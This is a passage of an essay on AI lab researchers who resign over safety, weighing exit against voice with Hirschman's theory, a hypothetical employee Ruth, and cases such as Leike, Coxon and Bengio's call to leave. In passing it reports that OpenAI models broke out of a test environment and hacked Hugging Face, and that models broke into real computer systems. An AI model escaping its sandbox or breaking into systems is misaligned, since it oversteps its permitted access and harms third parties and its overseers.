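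Ruth can compare the law with the list of events she gave her friend. If her lab releases a model with a serious unfixed danger, SB 53 gives her a reason to go to the attorney general before the press, because the law would protect her for doing so and the attorney general might act sooner than the board. If managers ask her to sign a report on tests her team didn't finish, California law may protect her refusal, provided that signing would have involved her in something illegal.

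Her remaining entry was a promise to say publicly on 1 December that less than five weeks of testing is too short. She would be criticising her employer's judgement without alleging a violation or describing a particular model, so none of these laws clearly protects her. She would be safer if some colleagues who agree with her said it on the same day.

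## When leaving is the only way to speak

If no colleague will join Ruth on 1 December, she could resign and criticise the testing schedule as a former employee. A resignation with public reasons is exit and voice at once. It is the only way left to speak when four conditions hold:

1. Internal voice has failed, or nobody inside could grant what she wants.
2. Her employer forbids public voice, or would make her pay too much for it.
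3. Leaving removes that obstacle.
4. Somebody who can act on the complaint will listen.

If the second condition fails, she can speak and keep her job. If the third fails, she gives up her job and still can't speak.

### Testing the conditions

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is the clearest case of internal voice failing. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time before they reached a breaking point. His team had also repeatedly asked for computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it.

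Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, had no such history of refused requests. His main objection was to the race between companies, which no manager at Anthropic could end alone. Internal voice may therefore be futile from the start when the complaint is about the whole industry, although a lab can still lobby for a general slowdown.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for artificial general intelligence, is a better example of the second condition. He left in October 2024 after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on everything he thought important. He accepted that companies need some limits on what employees publish, and had helped write OpenAI's. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning,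 also left more for independence than in protest. He quit Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, as Lichtenberg recounts, though he said Google had acted responsibly.

Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon's warning in public and kept their jobs, which is evidence against the second condition. Coxon was more junior and had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have had less freedom. He could probably have said, without resigning, that AI might kill everyone, but staying at the company would have been much harder after writing that it was not acting responsibly.

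Leaving doesn't always free employees to speak. Leike published his criticism on 17 May 2024, six days before OpenAI released most former staff from its non-disparagement clause, so as far as he could know, he was risking any vested shares he had. Confidentiality agreements also still apply after employees leave.

The size of the audience varies most of all. Lichtenberg compares three researchers' resignation posts. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million views, Leike drew 6.1 million, and Coxon passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to Americans having turned against the industry for other reasons. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left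 Google.

A large audience isn't evidence that a warning is true. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Ruth may not need a large audience either, since she might achieve more by persuading one official with the power to investigate.

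### Leaving quietly, publicly or speaking later

Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in February 2026 with friendly farewell posts, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Readers could not tell from the posts whether either man had any concern about safety. Managers may worry about a quiet exit and can ask for the reason, but the public learns almost nothing from it.

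Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation the same week in a New York Times essay that explained her objections.

Other people speak some time after they leave. When Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, he said he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems in alignment, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. Two years later, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He may have reached that estimate after leaving, so he wasn't necessarily hiding it while he worked there. His mild departure also left him on good enough terms with OpenAI to join its board in 2026.

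Waiting to speak publicly gives a former employee time to consult a lawyer and find work. But journalists lose interest, and what she knows goes out of date.

Whether people leave quietly or publicly also affects those who stay. In the open letter example, the ten researchers had thresholds from 0 to 9. If the three boldest resign without giving a reason, nobody signs, because the other seven each need to see at least three dissenters and now see none. If the same three instead resign and publicly support the letter, the researcher who needed three names signs, then the one who needed four, and so on until all seven have signed.

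### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics at Cambridge, spent about three years on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 looking for a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). On 8 September, after four months there, he announced on X that he had resigned, and he left the industry.

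He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. In the passages that Nolan quotes, he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

In The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of an interview with Time, Coxon gave two reasons for leaving: AI development was speeding up, and it was not under control. No single discovery prompted his decision. AI systems had recently solved long-standing mathematical problems, and he feared that similar progress in AI research would be self-reinforcing. OpenAI's models had also broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which made him see AI systems escaping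 human control as a realistic prospect. Asked whether he regretted his work on the technology, he answered "Definitely", though he added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

Coxon also admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). This weakens any reading of his post as an exposé. He was worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that staff were sometimes too suspicious of OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

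The admission is compatible with his accusation, because a company can follow all its own safety rules and still act irresponsibly if those rules are too weak for what it is building. But an outsider can't investigate whether the rules are too weak as easily as whether the company skipped a test. Someone who thinks Anthropic's participation makes the race safer could also accept everything Coxon observed and still reject his conclusion.

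Before resigning, he discussed the decision with many colleagues, and they broadly agreed that the industry's course carried significant risks. He said they stayed because they were fatalistic about the race, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. He knew these people, but he was describing their motives after deciding to leave, and some of them might have called their attitude realism rather than fatalism.

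He also said that people at Anthropic debated the dangers openly within the company, whereas OpenAI was more guarded. He attributed this partly to leaks, which made it hard to talk frankly or to know what executives really thought. If he is right, employees who leak to the press can make it harder for their colleagues to speak up internally.

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". They could speak up without resigning, so he was using his own exit to ask them to use their voice.

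By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, and the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her followers to take it seriously. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz dismissed the post as "sanctimonious doomer posting".

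Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of a warning that managers had ignored and no project that somebody could shut down. This is partly unfair, because Coxon said he hadn't seen a compromise at Anthropic, so he couldn't produce evidence of one. He also told Time that, at a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to use powerful internal models to speed up the development of their successors. But a regulator who read his post would have found nothing to inspect. Forlini also saw an advantage in the lack of detail, because colleagues might find it easier to speak if nobody expected proof.

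### How specific the other leavers were

| | Company and date | Main reason given | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jan Leike** | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products, and his team lacked computing power | Whether OpenAI was keeping its published promise |
| **Miles Brundage** | OpenAI, October 2024 | He wanted to publish freely and be less biased | The company's publication rules, if it disclosed them |
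| **Mrinank Sharma** | Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set aside what matters most, in a world "in peril" | Very little |
| **Zoë Hitzig** | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | How the advertisements work and whether the rules change |
| **Jacob Coxon** | Anthropic, September 2026 | Both companies were racing towards self-improving AI | Their plans for automating research |
| **David Robinson** | OpenAI, autumn 2026 | He called the company's culture "broken" | Little without examples |

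Landymore reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He was therefore in a good position to say something specific, but his two-page letter, though it had footnotes, referred to the company only vaguely. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Anthropic thanked him and told CNN that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. A general warning gives a company no specific claim to answer, so the company can reply by correcting a job title.

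Hitzig's objection was narrower and easier to discuss. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig worried that the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". Like Coxon, she was predicting misconduct rather than reporting any, but she identified the rules OpenAI might break.

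Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so his judgement of its culture deserves attention. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports in October 2026. An outsider with only these two general statements cannot tell which to believe.

Leike's post was more precise than Coxon's, naming a shortage that anyone could compare with a published promise, but it drew about 4% as many views. Departing employees may need to write different things depending on whether they want attention or an inquiry, or to publish a short warning first and a detailed complaint afterwards.

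### Why a costly exit is more believable

Giving up shares to speak is what economists call a costly signal, an action worth taking only for someone who means what they say. Suppose being believed is worth b to an insincere employee and s to a sincere one, and leaving costs either of them c. Leaving separates the two if

b < c < s

In the example of Ruth's share grant, resigning at month 4 instead of month 6 costs her 6,000 shares, worth $300,000. An employee who only wanted to raise the company's valuation would do better to wait, but a sincere one might leave at month 4 because they thought an earlier warning was worth more than $300,000.

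Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, which also removed a financial motive for hyping the company. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. She noted that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested shares. Those researchers may have been just as sincere, but their resignations gave people who suspected them of marketing less reason to change their minds than Coxon's did.

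Leaving rules out only those motives whose rewards are smaller than what the leaver gives up. Coxon kept equity in OpenAI, so in theory he could have profited by damaging its rival. That motive poorly explains his post, because he also accused OpenAI and told Time that more people there were working just for the money. Leike moved to Anthropic, a competitor of the company he had criticised, so a suspicious reader has more reason to question his motives. Someone might also leave for fame or a better job, so outsiders should ask what a leaver gains as well as what she loses.

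Coxon's fear is worth hearing because he had seen how two labs train their models. But giving up his shares does not strengthen his argument that competition will lead Anthropic to cut corners.

### What leaving loses

A former employee can no longer see new test results or ask a colleague what happened in a meeting. This is a particular problem for Coxon because he predicted that pressure would lead Anthropic to skip steps, and he won't be there to notice if it does.

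Inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Nolan reported that on 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Coxon had left OpenAI months earlier, so he couldn't speak about that model from experience. Ruth's account of three-week tests would interest a legislator in December, but by the following summer her old employer could reply that it had changed the process. She might not know whether that was true.

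An employee who leaves also loses the ability to threaten to leave. Ruth's managers might restore her testing time to keep her, but after she has gone they have one fewer reason to do so.

The company also loses a critic, often one of its most committed. Hirschman explained why in the fourth chapter of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a product's price rises, the first buyers to leave are those who barely thought it worth the old price. But if its quality falls, the buyers who care most about quality suffer most and will pay extra for something better, so they leave first if an alternative exists.

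Suppose Ruth's lab used to score 10 for caution and now scores 6. Ruth would give up $50,000 a year for each extra point her employer scores, and her colleague Tom would give up $5,000. A more careful employer scores 9 and pays $100,000 a year less than the lab, while a less careful one scores 4 and pays $25,000 more.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Net gain from moving to the more careful employer** | $50,000 | −$85,000 |
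| **Net gain from moving to the less careful employer** | −$75,000 | $15,000 |

If only the more careful employer is hiring, Ruth leaves and Tom stays. If only the less careful one is, Tom leaves and Ruth stays to argue. Hirschman drew the same distinction. His theory implies that the most concerned people leave first when they can move to something better, not that they always do.

Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits this pattern, since he was looking for more caution. After that, he had no lab more careful than Anthropic to move to. An uncomfortable implication of the chapter is that each good job funders create at independent safety organisations makes it easier for the most worried lab employees to leave, and may make the remaining staff less worried overall.

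How much the lab loses depends on what the person leaving did there. Many of the prominent researchers who had left with warnings worked on safety, but Coxon helped make models more capable. When he left, the lab lost someone worried about the risks in a part of the company where such people may be rarer. It also lost some of the skill that it used to compete in the race he objects to.

Hirschman was one of the young Jews who emigrated from Germany after Hitler took power. Heins (2020) quotes a 1974 preface in which Hirschman wrote that they left behind a severely weakened community. He added that effective voice was no longer possible there whether they left or stayed, but that the true origin of his book might still be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt".

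### When exit strengthens voice

Exit and voice can work together. Hirschman revised his view in a 1993 essay, *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. For most of East Germany's forty years, leaving and protesting had been alternatives, since discontented people who reached the West were no longer there to complain. But in 1989, mass flight and mass demonstrations together brought the government down.

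The people who fled mostly wanted a better life for themselves, but so many left, and so visibly, that their private decisions became a public event. Hirschman argued that the exodus alarmed loyal citizens who had no intention of leaving, and some of them finally spoke out. Would-be emigrants had been shouting "We want out", and demonstrators in Leipzig answered with "We're staying here", a slogan the authorities had more reason to fear.

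Something similar happened on a tiny scale at Anthropic, where Hubinger and Marks, who were staying, supported Coxon's warning within about a day.

East Germany also differed from a lab in important ways. Its citizens could move to a larger and richer German state that accepted them automatically, and a country can't function without its population. Anthropic can replace one researcher, and probably many. If many researchers left one lab for another, it would hurt the first lab without slowing the industry.

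Too much exit can also cost a protest its organisers. The sociologist Steven Pfaff studied both effects in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006). In earlier work with Hyojoung Kim, he had found that protest across East German counties tended to rise with emigration up to a point and then fall. People learned from a few departures how discontented their neighbours were, but many departures broke up the friendships through which they organised protests. At a lab, two or three public resignations might encourage a safety team to speak, but if fifteen of its twenty members left, the other five might have nobody to plan a letter with.

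### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned, Bengio wrote an open letter to researchers who had trained under him or on his work. He said that anyone who truly prioritises safety should leave the frontier companies.

Altman and Amodei had just spoken at the UN Security Council, and Bengio thought their speeches were very similar to his own. Altman had said "We have a choice in front of us". But Bengio argued that the heads of the labs were not acting as if they believed this, since they had given safety research a lower priority and kept pushing towards AI that improves itself. He rejected the argument that the United States must build such AI before China does, and each American company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

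He compared the situation with 1946, when the United States proposed putting atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because, in his account, neither side would leave the race first. A researcher can leave without waiting for anyone else, which is part of the appeal of his advice. But the lab stays in the race after one researcher leaves, so the comparison is a better argument for an agreement between companies or countries than for individual resignations.

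Bengio conceded that insiders have better information and resources, and said he was not judging those who stay. He asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink, which is a question about complicity as well as results.

Bengio also offered an alternative. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, his non-profit, and he had a plan to raise billions. He was recruiting as well as advising, though for an organisation with no shareholders. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing power, $200 million would pay for 50 people for four years, far fewer than the more than a thousand lab employees who had signed the July letter.

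Marks and the Google DeepMind researcher in the 2025 debate had already defended their decisions to stay. People who share their view can also object that the call to leave would work best on the wrong people, because researchers who don't prioritise safety have no reason to follow it. If it succeeded completely, the labs would keep only the people who weren't worried.

Bengio would presumably reply that worried employees have been inside the labs for years and the race has accelerated anyway. The disagreement is mainly about how much those employees have prevented, which is hard to measure. His advice is strongest for people like Coxon, whose work makes models more powerful, so doing it well doesn't restrain the lab. It is weaker for someone who has stopped a dangerous release and could do so again. Ruth, who has objected to three rushed schedules and changed none of them, falls in between.

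### What companies did afterwards

Some of the caution that might be credited to Coxon's resignation came before it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some evaluations and some training after their models broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026, as Nolan and Fortune reported. The July letter, which had support from company leaders, also came before the resignation.

After Coxon resigned, Anthropic delayed its next large training run, which he would presumably have welcomed, but the timing alone doesn't show that his resignation caused the delay. The break-ins, the July letter and the attention of politicians were also reasons to be more careful. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention after his post, but add that company leaders' own calls for a slowdown contributed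 to it.

Anthropic still listed its shares on 19 November, ten weeks after the resignation. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that scientists and other public figures had published a statement the day before accusing the company of taking severe risks, and that it soon had more than 1,000 signatories. Coxon had not asked Anthropic to cancel the listing, so the listing doesn't show whether he failed, but it does show how little the warnings affected the company's access to money.

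A resignation deserves more credit for a company's decision when the decision addresses a specific complaint and comes soon after it. Kokotajlo had refused to accept terms that let OpenAI threaten to cancel vested equity, and OpenAI dropped the threat six days after Piper reported it. His refusal clearly helped, but it was effective only because a reporter made the threat public.

Leike's case is more doubtful. When he complained that his team lacked computing power, Altman thanked him and promised to do more. That August, when Leike's team no longer existed, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company, according to TIME. This seemed to answer Leike's complaint, but five US senators had asked about the original promise in July and may have prompted the statement. The new wording was also looser, because the original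 promise was for research on controlling superintelligence, whereas safety work across a company could include ordinary chatbot filters.

The effect on colleagues is easier to trace than any effect on managers. Hubinger, Marks and Benton were all openly responding to Coxon. Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" in a post quoted by Lichtenberg.
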